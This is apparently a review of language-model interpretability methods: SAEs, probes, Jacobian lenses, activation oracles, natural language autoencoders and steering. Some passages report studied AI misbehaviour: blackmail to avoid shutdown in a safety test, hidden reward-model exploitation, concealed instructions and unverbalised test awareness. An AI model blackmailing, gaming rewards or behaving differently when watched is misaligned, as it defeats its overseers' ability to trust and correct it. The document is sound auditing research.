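The SAE with directions near their random start matched the fully trained one on editing and came close on labelling, with an average score of 0.88 compared with 0.90. No single restricted SAE matched the trained one on every test, although Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their restricted SAEs match trained ones. The fully trained SAE was clearly ahead on variance explained and on probing with five latents. Across all the models and layers they tested, it was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 on editing.

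Keeping latents "near random" also still leaves room for learning. A latent that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can turn by up to 37 degrees. If it starts at right angles to a concept's direction, it can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with that direction, compared with about 0.02 by chance in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. With a stricter limit of 0.95, it could reach only 0.31, yet the editing score was still 0.681 and the score for probing with one latent was 0.637.

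The encoder can still learn in both versions that restrict directions, so a latent can respond to a concept even if its own direction is a poor estimate of a_i. The labelling test depends only on when a latent is active, so it can't detect this. A high score is evidence that the concept is readable, but the tests in the table don't establish that the SAE has identified its direction. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, and suggest that new types of SAE should have to clearly beat the restricted versions.

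### Comparison with linear probes

If latents correspond to a network's concepts, a classifier built on a few of them might need less data than an ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page, using activations from Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this classifier with five standard methods applied directly to h.

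They imitated a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then measures its AUROC on new data. With plenty of balanced data, adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average AUROC. Adding them did not improve the average when training examples were few or one class was rare. In a direct comparison on mislabelled training data, SAE probes also had no advantage over logistic regression.

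SAE probes also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but it scored only 0.64 on French translations and was completely inactive on the French phrase. Removing latents that looked irrelevant to the task raised this probe's AUROC by just 0.024, so the main problem was that the relevant latent recognised only the English wording.

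Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes had a slight advantage on one dataset when they used each latent's highest value over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues first used only the last token, and SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. When they switched to each latent's highest value, the share rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also included ordinary probes that take a weighted average over all tokens.

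Latents did help the researchers notice flaws in their data. In a collection of human-written and AI-written texts, one of the latents that best predicted which were which responded mainly to punctuation. It was predictive because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Examining an ordinary probe in the same way revealed the same flaw.

Kantamneni and colleagues themselves point out that these weak results don't prove the latents are wrong, since even a perfect dictionary might improve only slightly on linear probes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the dictionaries that SAEs learn rather than sparse coding itself. Their simulations support this, but on real activations their method beats linear probes by only 0.17 points, which is too little to settle the matter.

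*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) gives a third reply in its title. A test with labelled examples can't measure how useful SAEs are for discovery, because someone must already know a concept to label examples of it. This seems to be the best argument for SAEs, though the doubts about whether their latents are real concepts matter more when SAEs are used for discovery.

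### When a dictionary is unique

If several sparse dictionaries could describe the same activations equally well, there would be no reason to expect different runs to agree. Peng and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions the alternatives are very limited. Let the true dictionary have N directions of length 1, with at most k concepts active on any input. The theorem assumes the following:

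- Every activation is exactly h = Σ z_i a_i, with no noise and no negative strengths.
- For some fixed γ above zero, |Σ v_i a_i| is at least γ|v| for every list of numbers v with at most 2k nonzero entries. This is one half of the restricted isometry property. Any competing dictionary must meet the same condition for its own number of active concepts.
- Every set of k concepts occurs together, with strengths varied enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all.

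Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe every activation with fewer than k concepts. Another dictionary with N directions and at most k active at once must be the true dictionary with its directions in a different order. A dictionary with fewer than N directions must use at least 2k concepts on some input. The theorem doesn't rule out a different dictionary of the same size that sometimes uses more than k concepts, or a larger one that uses k.

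A small example reaches the limit of 2k. Suppose three concepts have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and only one is active at a time, so k = 1. A dictionary with only the first two directions can produce every activation, but it has to combine both to describe the third concept.

The hardest part of the proof is to show that a competitor using fewer than 2k concepts can't be smaller:

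1. Show that the competitor can write each true direction a_i as a sparse sum of its own directions, and draw a link from a_i to every direction in that sum.
2. Show that any group of up to 2k true directions has links to at least as many of the competitor's directions.
3. Extend this to groups of every size. A result called Hall's theorem then gives each true direction a different partner in the competing dictionary, which must therefore have at least N directions.

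The third assumption is the least realistic. "Labrador" always comes with "dog", so a set of concepts can't include the first without the second. In such cases we can subtract any positive multiple μ of the broad direction a_1 from the narrow direction a_2 without changing h:

z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 = (z_1 + μz_2) a_1 + z_2 (a_2 − μa_1).

The narrow concept's direction is then no longer unique. But each concept is still active on the same inputs, so a latent could still detect "Labrador" correctly.

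The theorem also assumes that a sparse dictionary exists. To make this assumption testable, Peng and colleagues proved a second result about dictionaries that are too small to hold every concept. If such a dictionary has m directions, uses the right k and comes close to the lowest possible error, it approximately recovers the most common concepts, namely those whose frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the combined frequency of all concepts beyond the m most common. This result also needs conditions on the data, including that no two concepts always occur together. It fits Korznikov and colleagues' simulations, in which SAEs found mainly the most common concepts.

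The result implies that many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues checked this on two embedding models, with SAEs of up to 131,072 latents. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of directions for gemini-embedding-2 and 69% for llama-embed-nemotron-8b had a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. This much agreement would be surprising if training had left most directions near unrelated random starting points. It supports the idea that these models have stable concepts for SAEs to find, although a direction could also recur because the same merged concept is useful to SAEs of every size.

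Embedding models produce one vector for a whole text, and Peng and colleagues did not test their method on the residual streams of language models. Their guarantee also applies only if training comes close to the lowest possible error. Simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest this can be difficult when there are thousands of concepts.

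## Turning activations into words

Probes and sparse autoencoders need a separate step to name concepts, but newer methods turn an activation vector directly into words. Lenses list the tokens that the vector makes a model more likely to write, activation oracles answer questions about the vector, and natural language autoencoders describe it in a few short paragraphs. Interventions show that a lens often names concepts the model uses, but a lens can only name concepts that fit in one token. Free-text descriptions can express far more, but the language model that writes them may draw on the input text or its own knowledge, or make things up.

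### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

Every transformer already has a step that turns a vector into words. After the last layer, the model rescales the activation vector h to norm(h) and takes its inner product with a direction w_i for each token i in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities, giving softmax(W_U norm(h)), where W_U is the matrix whose rows are the w_i. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to activations from earlier layers.

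The logit lens works if the earlier layer represents a word along the same direction as the last layer does. Suppose instead that a middle layer represents "nine" along (1, 0), the last layer represents it along (0, 1), and the layers between them convert the first direction into the second. The inner product of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is zero, so the logit lens does not detect the word in the middle layer.

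Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for such changes by measuring them. They use the Jacobian, a table of derivatives with d rows and d columns. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final-layer vector changes when one number in h changes slightly. Let h_l(t) be the activation vector at layer l and position t. The Jacobian lens uses the average

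J_l = E[∂h_final(t′)/∂h_l(t)]

over 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. Its readout is

softmax(W_U norm(J_l h)).

In the example, J_l maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the lens outputs "nine". For their main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

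Averaging over many prompts separates a concept's general link to a word from its effect in one context. A direction for "spider" might raise the score of "eight" in a question about legs and the score of "web" in a story, but its most consistent effect should be on the word "spider" itself.

Up to rescaling, the score of token i is ⟨b_i, h⟩, where b_i = J_lᵀ w_i and J_lᵀ is the transpose of J_l. The lens is therefore a set of linear readouts, one per token, and interference limits it as it does any linear readout. Its readout directions come from the model's derivatives, so unlike a probe, it needs no labelled examples.

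Another correction, the tuned lens, trains a map at each layer to predict the model's final output, so it predicts that output well but shows intermediate steps poorly. On a question about Mars whose answer was "red", the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. (Layers are numbered from 0 to 100 regardless of how many the model has.) The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but it returned fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that each require a known but unstated concept. The Jacobian lens was the most reliable on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two.

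### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than h has dimensions, so the lens directions overlap, and combinations of enough of them can produce any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of sparse sums Σ z_i b_i, in which no z_i is negative and at most k are positive, with k usually 25 or less. To find the part of an activation that lies in the J-space, they search for the sparse sum closest to the activation.

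They estimate that this part explains at most 10 percentage points more of the variance of the activations than the same number of random directions would. The estimate may be low because they build h from readout directions, which can differ from the concept directions that make up h. In the "cat" and "happy" example, a sum built from b_cat could account for only 64% of the squared length of a_cat.

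About 25 lens vectors are typically active above chance, but the model doesn't necessarily hold 25 separate ideas. When it read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far ranked in the lens's top 25 in at least one layer, and only one or two did in a single layer. When the words shared a category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words on the list ranked in the top 25 in at least one layer after the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet. The lens probably detected the category through the words associated with it.

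Readouts are informative only between about layer 38 and layer 92. Those from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers mainly give the next token. The early layers may contain little that the model could put into words, or a single average map from those layers to the final layer may be too crude.

An experiment that didn't use the lens suggests that the model does change around layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country towards the other as the mixture changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country until the mixture reached a certain proportion, then switched abruptly to the other. This supports the boundary, but earlier layers could still contain concepts that the lens can't read.

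### Exchanging and removing what the lens reads

Because the lens directions come from derivatives of the output, adding one to h should make the model more likely to write the corresponding word. It is a harder test to see whether the lens also finds concepts that the model uses to work out a different word. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by exchanging pairs of concepts, s and t. They put b_s and b_t side by side in a matrix V and used its pseudoinverse V⁺ to find the amounts of b_s and b_t that best fit h. The exchange is then

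c = V⁺h, h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c),

where "swap" exchanges the two entries of c. For example, if b_s = (1, 0, 0), b_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 0, 5), then c = (2, 0) and h′ = (1.2, 1.6, 5). The third entry lies outside the plane of the two directions, so it stays the same.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the activations at every position changes the answer to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this one, swapping in a random replacement from the same category produced the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

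Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers directly, which suggests that the model computed the answer from the intermediate concept. If exchanging the concepts worked only because the vector for "ant" happens to contain some of the vector for "6", both exchanges should take effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the rest of a concept's representation matters as much. They estimated each concept's full direction without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about the concept and subtracting an average over other concepts. They split this direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped concepts along each part. In the naming test, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. A swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely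 answers. In the two-step test, the new answer had to become the most likely one.

| Direction used for the exchange | Success in naming test | Success in two-step test |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space readings held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the naming test and 10–15% in the two-step test, but it produced most of the effect. For the last row, Gurnee and colleagues kept the relevant lens readings at their original values throughout the model, so that later layers couldn't recompute the concept and write it back into the J-space. The method itself creates some of the contrast, because it picks directions to which the output is sensitive on average. This selection explains the naming results better than the two-step results, because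 the word exchanged in the two-step test isn't the answer.

For a broader test, they removed the ten most active lens directions from h at every position, across a band of layers. They left in the directions for the model's ten most likely output tokens, to target intermediate steps rather than the answer. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Translation, summarisation and sonnet writing fell below the level of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. On GSM8K, the model lost much less accuracy when it could write out its working.

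These results fit the idea that the J-space holds intermediate steps, but removing ten directions at every position is a large change that could damage the model more generally. The near-normal scores on multiple-choice questions are evidence against such damage, though not conclusive, because small errors can accumulate over a long translation but not in a single choice.

A more selective removal changed Sonnet 4.5's behavior in a safety test where it manages a company's email and could blackmail an executive to avoid a shutdown. Before the model writes anything, the lens shows "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". After the removal of a set of directions for words like "fake" and "fictional", the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds,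 so recognising the test only partly explained its good behavior.

### What the lens misses

Gurnee and colleagues found that exchanges often fail when the original word has only a weak reading. One test applied the same exchange to different questions, so replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 exchanges succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match those of the number tokens.

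A model can also use a concept without using its lens direction. After researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in Sonnet 4.5's activations, the model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence they had inserted. The lens read "Spanish" in all of these tasks.

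Similarly, when the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right column, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet the lens showed no numbers. When the model was asked for a line's length, numbers appeared in the lens, and changing them changed the answer. A word's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the activation lacks the concept, and its presence doesn't prove that the current task depends on that concept.

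The vocabulary is another limit. The lens can read "blackmail" only as the fragment "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. Nor does it show how the concepts in its list relate to one another. To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues tried a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude wrote short passages that ended just before w would appear. The direction for w is

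(C + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where μ_w is the average activation at the end of those passages, μ is the average over all words, C is the covariance of the activations, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. This is a standard formula for separating two groups, here the contexts in which w comes next and all the others. Using these directions, an exchange of "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Like the tuned lens, however, the template lens sometimes jumps to the final answer, and someone still has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

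### Activation oracles

An activation oracle takes activation vectors as part of its prompt and answers questions about them in ordinary language, so it has no fixed vocabulary. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles by fine-tuning copies of the models whose activations they were to read. The prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and a placeholder token for each activation vector. If g is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder after its second layer, the method replaces it with

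g′ = g + |g| h/|h|.

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as g, so neither vector dominates the sum. It also discards the length of h, so the oracle receives the relative strengths of the concepts but not their overall scale.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about the assistant's hidden instructions, based on activations from conversations in which it followed them.
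- Yes-or-no questions about a text, from seven existing classification datasets.
- Predictions of up to 20 tokens before or after the stretch of text that produced the activations. Any text can supply examples for this task without labels.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on tasks unlike those in training, using models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned to hold hidden knowledge. The oracles' training data had included no activations from fine-tuned models. In one test, 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, a version of Llama 3.3 70B followed encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle described these instructions correctly 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier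 internal method.

They also fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, such as a favorite food, and then gave the models only a person's name as input. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions about the person correctly, compared with 5% for models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. More varied training generally helped. Ten of the 12 combinations of model and task gave their best results with all three kinds of training example.

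The oracles are poorly calibrated because they aren't trained to express uncertainty. An oracle that names the secret word only 21% of the time often gives an answer even when its confidence is low. Karvonen and colleagues point out that simpler methods can be good enough. For example, an oracle could detect some false statements that a model had made up, but so could an ordinary prompt.

### The input text and the describer's own knowledge

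An oracle's correct answer may show nothing about how the target model processes the text. Since an activation vector almost always identifies the input text, the oracle could in effect recover the text and answer from that. It could also identify the subject and answer using information from its own training.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested these explanations on two earlier methods. Latent Interpretation Tuning is the trained method that activation oracles extend. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of a model that has had no special training. They used factual questions of the kind used to evaluate such methods, for example about a country's currency. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model only the input text and the question.

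| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Latent Interpretation Tuning | 64% | 61% |
| Text and question only | 64% | 68% |

On average, access to the activations gave no advantage over the text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations at all positions and gave the result to an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, which also answered 64% of the questions correctly. The scores on these tasks don't show whether the trained method works by reconstructing the text.

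In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues gave the describing model and the target model different knowledge. The descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge. When the target model lacked a fact that the describing model had, the describing model generated an answer from its own knowledge.

The tests with secret words and invented people largely avoid both problems, because the answers are neither in the text nor among the facts the oracle has learned. These tests are the best evidence that oracles read something else from the activations, but the scores above were only 14% to 35%. A high score on ordinary factual questions is much weaker evidence.

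### Natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question changed the oracles' scores by up to 10%. Their main method, the natural language autoencoder, compresses an activation into text and then rebuilds the activation from the text, much as an SAE rebuilds it from a few latents. It needs no questions or labelled answers.

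The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads the description and returns an estimate ĥ. Training minimises the average of |h − ĥ|², after scaling every activation to length 1.

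The verbaliser has to choose definite words, so ordinary gradient descent can't pass corrections from ĥ back through the text. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, a form of trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of activations from a large body of text.
2. Have the verbaliser write descriptions of them.
3. Have the reconstructor produce ĥ from each description, and give the description a higher reward the smaller |h − ĥ|² is.
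4. Make the verbaliser more likely to write the descriptions with high rewards, with a penalty that discourages it from drifting too far from its original way of writing.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

When both halves started as plain copies, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the input text. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

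These figures are much higher than the J-space's share of at most 10%, but that doesn't mean the descriptions better capture what the model uses. The reconstructor is a language model, so it can fill in whatever usually accompanies the content of a description. The exchange tests also showed that a small share of a concept's variance can produce most of the concept's effect.

### Invented detail and edited descriptions

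The reward does not require descriptions to be true or readable, so the two halves could develop a private code in which odd word choices carry information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French before reconstruction. These changes reduced the variance explained only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

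A bigger problem is that the descriptions make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that wasn't in the passage. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby positions were right more often than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim also hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. Researchers could check these claims against the input, but they have nothing similar for checking claims about the model's reasoning, so nobody knows how often those are false.

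Editing a description can test whether it names something that affects the output. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually rhymes it with "rabbit", and descriptions of the activation at the end of the first line already mention rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbits in the description to mice (and "habit" to "house"), reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to h. When the added vector was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, but the method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were incoherent. Replacing h with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. So the description captured part of what determined the rhyme, but the reconstruction wasn't good enough to replace the activation.

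The word "mouse" in the edited text might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse". Another edit avoided this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number, but the hidden instructions rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually wrote an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did, although the new word didn't indicate which number to write. However, the model's original behavior depended on small details of the prompt.

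### Audits with natural language autoencoders

Anthropic used the descriptions in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The auditors therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. They didn't have to trust the descriptions because they could check the training data, so a false description would have led only to a fruitless search.

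It is harder to confirm that a model suspects a test when its output doesn't mention one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random positions in each response and flagged the response if any description indicated awareness of a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. When they made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic, the rate of flagged responses fell or stayed the same in all 11.

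These comparisons support the method as a relative measure, but the percentages depend on how many positions are checked. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, checking 50 per response would produce false alarms on about 5% of responses. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the model openly wrote that it was in a test in more responses than the method flagged, because the 50 positions often missed the relevant passage.

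The most demanding trial used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from fabricated documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Researchers had then trained it to exploit these flaws and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the root cause of this behavior. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do so without access to the training data, while SAEs gave no reliable improvement. The autoencoder didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining data, because they often found the fabricated documents almost immediately. It also didn't significantly increase the number of individual quirks that agents found.

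The verbaliser in this trial started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge from the fabricated documents. It may have recalled this knowledge instead of reading it from the activations, much as the describing models did in the experiment by Li and colleagues. An auditor benefits either way, but only reading from the activations would show what the model represents while it answers. There is some evidence that the verbaliser at least partly read the activations, because verbalisers for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. If the knowledge had come only from the verbaliser's weights, the choice of layer should have mattered less.

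## Adding a concept direction to change behaviour

Adding a multiple of a concept's direction to an activation vector can make a model write about that concept or act on it. This method, called steering, needs no retraining. In the main published comparisons, though, a written instruction works better, and steering strongly enough to bring out the concept tends to make the rest of the answer worse. Superposition is part of the reason, because adding one direction also changes the readings of every concept whose direction overlaps with it.

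### From a direction to a steered model

A typical steering experiment goes as follows.

1. Get a direction v. The usual sources are the difference of means between texts with and without the concept, and the direction â_i of an SAE latent whose label matches the concept.
2. Choose a layer and the token positions to change. Many experiments change every position.
3. Choose a strength s, usually by trying several values on a few prompts.
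4. Run the model, replace h with h + s v at the chosen places, and let the later layers compute as usual.
5. On new prompts, measure how often the intended behaviour appears, how fluent the text is, and whether the model can still do unrelated tasks.

How strong a push is depends on the length of h. Templeton and colleagues rescaled activations so that their average squared length equalled the width d, which gives a length of about 64 when d is 4,096. A push of 20 is moderate at that length, but it would be twice as long as an activation of length 10. *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), therefore sets the strength as a multiple of the highest activation recorded for each concept.

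Researchers who steer with SAE latents often clamp the latent to a chosen value α instead of adding a fixed amount. They encode h, replace ẑ_i with α, decode the result, and add back the residue that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Everything except the chosen latent cancels out, which leaves

h′ = h + (α − ẑ_i) â_i.

Clamping a latent to α is also an addition, but the amount added depends on the input. If the latent is at α, nothing changes, and if it is above α, clamping lowers it. A third option is to multiply a component by a constant. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), treats this separately from adding vectors. Multiplying can strengthen a concept that is already active but can't introduce one whose strength is zero.

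In the best-known case of clamping, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then briefly let the public talk to a version steered this way, called Golden Gate Claude, which made steering famous. Shi and colleagues point out that Templeton's team had tuned the steering strengths by hand and published selected successes. The case is therefore good evidence that one latent can have a strong and recognisable effect, but it doesn't show how often steering succeeds.

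### How one push moves many readings

Suppose we know a concept's direction exactly and add s a_i to h. The linear reading of any other concept j becomes

⟨b_j, h + s a_i⟩ = ⟨b_j, h⟩ + s ⟨b_j, a_i⟩.

The second term is the side effect. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 have a typical overlap of 1/64, so a push of strength 20 shifts the reading for each unrelated concept by about 0.3, up for some and down for others. 400 active concepts of strength 1 would cause about as much interference.

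These shifts matter most if later layers respond to readings above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and normally distributed overlaps, the push alone would lift about 5.5% of absent concepts over it, or 55,000 out of a million. Halving the strength to 10 cuts the share to 0.07%, or about 700, so damage can rise much faster than strength. The shifts are also the same at every position and on every input, unlike ordinary interference, which changes with the text, so a later layer can't remove them by averaging over positions.

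We could keep some chosen readings fixed by removing the part of the added vector that affects them. But in a space of d dimensions, at most d − 1 independent readings can stay fixed when the activation changes, so this can't protect every concept in superposition.

Impure directions and normalisation also cause side effects, independently of random overlap. In the earlier example where most cat texts were happy, the difference of means was a_cat + 0.6 a_happy, so a push that adds 10 to "cat" also adds 6 to "happy". This is about twenty times the typical shift from random overlap when the push is twice as strong. Normalisation shrinks what was already in h. If h has length 10 and the push has length 20 at right angles to it, the sum has length 22.4. When the next layer rescales this sum to a standard size, the original contents of h end up at only 45% of the size they would have had without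 the push.

Some additional changes don't count as side effects here. A model steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge should probably also mention San Francisco more often, but getting worse at arithmetic would be a side effect.

### When later layers suppress the disturbance

Superposition causes small errors when a network reads a concept, even without steering. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim looked for signs that GPT-2 Small corrects such errors. He rotated activations near the start of the model, at the last token of ten-token texts, towards random directions while keeping each activation's length fixed. The model's output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When he started instead from artificial activations with the same average and covariance as real ones, the output began to change right away.

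Real activations therefore seem to sit on plateaus, regions where small changes have little effect. Heimersheim suggests this is because a random push spreads over thousands of inactive concepts, raising each too little to pass the threshold at which later layers respond. He also allows that GPT-2 may instead behave oddly on activations unlike those it normally produces.

*Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025) traced the effect mainly to the nonlinear MLP layers of a larger model, GPT-2 Large. The experiment took two texts that differed only in the last token, moved the activation at that token gradually from one text's vector to the other's, and tracked the output. The output changed steadily for some pairs, but for others it stayed close to the first text's output, switched abruptly, and then stayed close to the second's. These plateaus became flatter with each additional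 layer between the change and the measurement, so the suppression builds up gradually across layers. Holding the outputs of the attention layers constant made little difference, but holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus entirely.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found that these regions become more defined as training progresses and as models get larger. Preliminary experiments in *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* suggest the same for models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

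This gives a steering push some chance of being selective. It adds 20 to the reading of one concept, which should be far over any threshold, and about 0.3 to the others, which later layers may remove. The protection is weakest in four situations:

- The push is large. A push of 20 at right angles to an activation of length 10 turns it by 63 degrees, well past the 40 degrees that GPT-2 Small tolerated.
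- Another concept's reading is already close to its threshold, so that a small shift is enough to switch it on or off.
- Few layers remain after the push. A shift added near the end of the network passes through few MLP layers before it reaches the output.
- The shift comes from an impure direction, which moves one unwanted concept a lot instead of many by a little.

Later layers may also correct errors in a steered activation less well than errors in the original activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations assembled from SAE latents have weaker plateaus around them than real activations do, and steered activations may resemble the assembled ones.

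The clearest measurements of what happens when steering moves activations far from normal come from image generators. According to Shi and colleagues, Cassano and colleagues tested methods that erase a concept by steering SAE latents with negative multipliers. At the median multiplier, between 44.7% and 100% of the edited activations had lengths outside the normal range, depending on the SAE. A judging model found visible flaws in 43.1% to 61% of the images, compared with 1% to 2% of images from the unmodified generators. Weaker multipliers left some of the concept in place.

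### What a steering test has to show

An output that shifts in the expected direction is weak evidence of control, because almost any large enough change to the activations alters the output. An intervention should pass four tests to count as controllable.

- **Graded response.** The behaviour grows with strength over some range, so that a user can choose a level between no effect and breakdown. Plateaus make this doubtful, since a push may do nothing up to a point and then change the answer all at once.
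- **Specificity.** Random directions of equal size don't produce the same behaviour.
- **Little side effect.** Unrelated concepts and abilities stay close to where they were at the strength actually used.
- **Success on new inputs.** The effect holds on prompts that played no part in choosing the direction, the layer or the strength.

Random directions used for comparison need to be chosen carefully. Heimersheim found that directions drawn evenly from the whole space affect GPT-2 much less than random directions that match the covariance of real activations. Almost any direction taken from real data would therefore seem unusually effective compared with the first kind. He originally reported that pushes towards other real activations changed the output sooner than covariance-matched random pushes, but later wrote that baseline effects might explain much of that difference too.

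A result from Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that steering can have a striking effect and still be far from passing all four tests. According to Shi and colleagues, a November 2025 update from Anthropic's researchers reported that the model answered 129 two-choice questions with 100% accuracy. Adding harmful intent reduced this to 48.1%, and steering against a single refusal latent brought it back to 93%. The latent clearly affects these answers, but the update included no broad test of side effects, and it measured accuracy, which is only an indirect sign of refusal.

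### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

In 2024 most evidence for steering still consisted of examples. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) proposed treating the logit lens, the tuned lens, SAEs and probes as versions of one procedure, so that the same test could apply to all of them. The procedure turns h into readings, edits one of them, and maps the readings back to a vector. For the logit lens, they raised the chosen token's score to a multiple of the highest score and mapped the scores back with a pseudoinverse.

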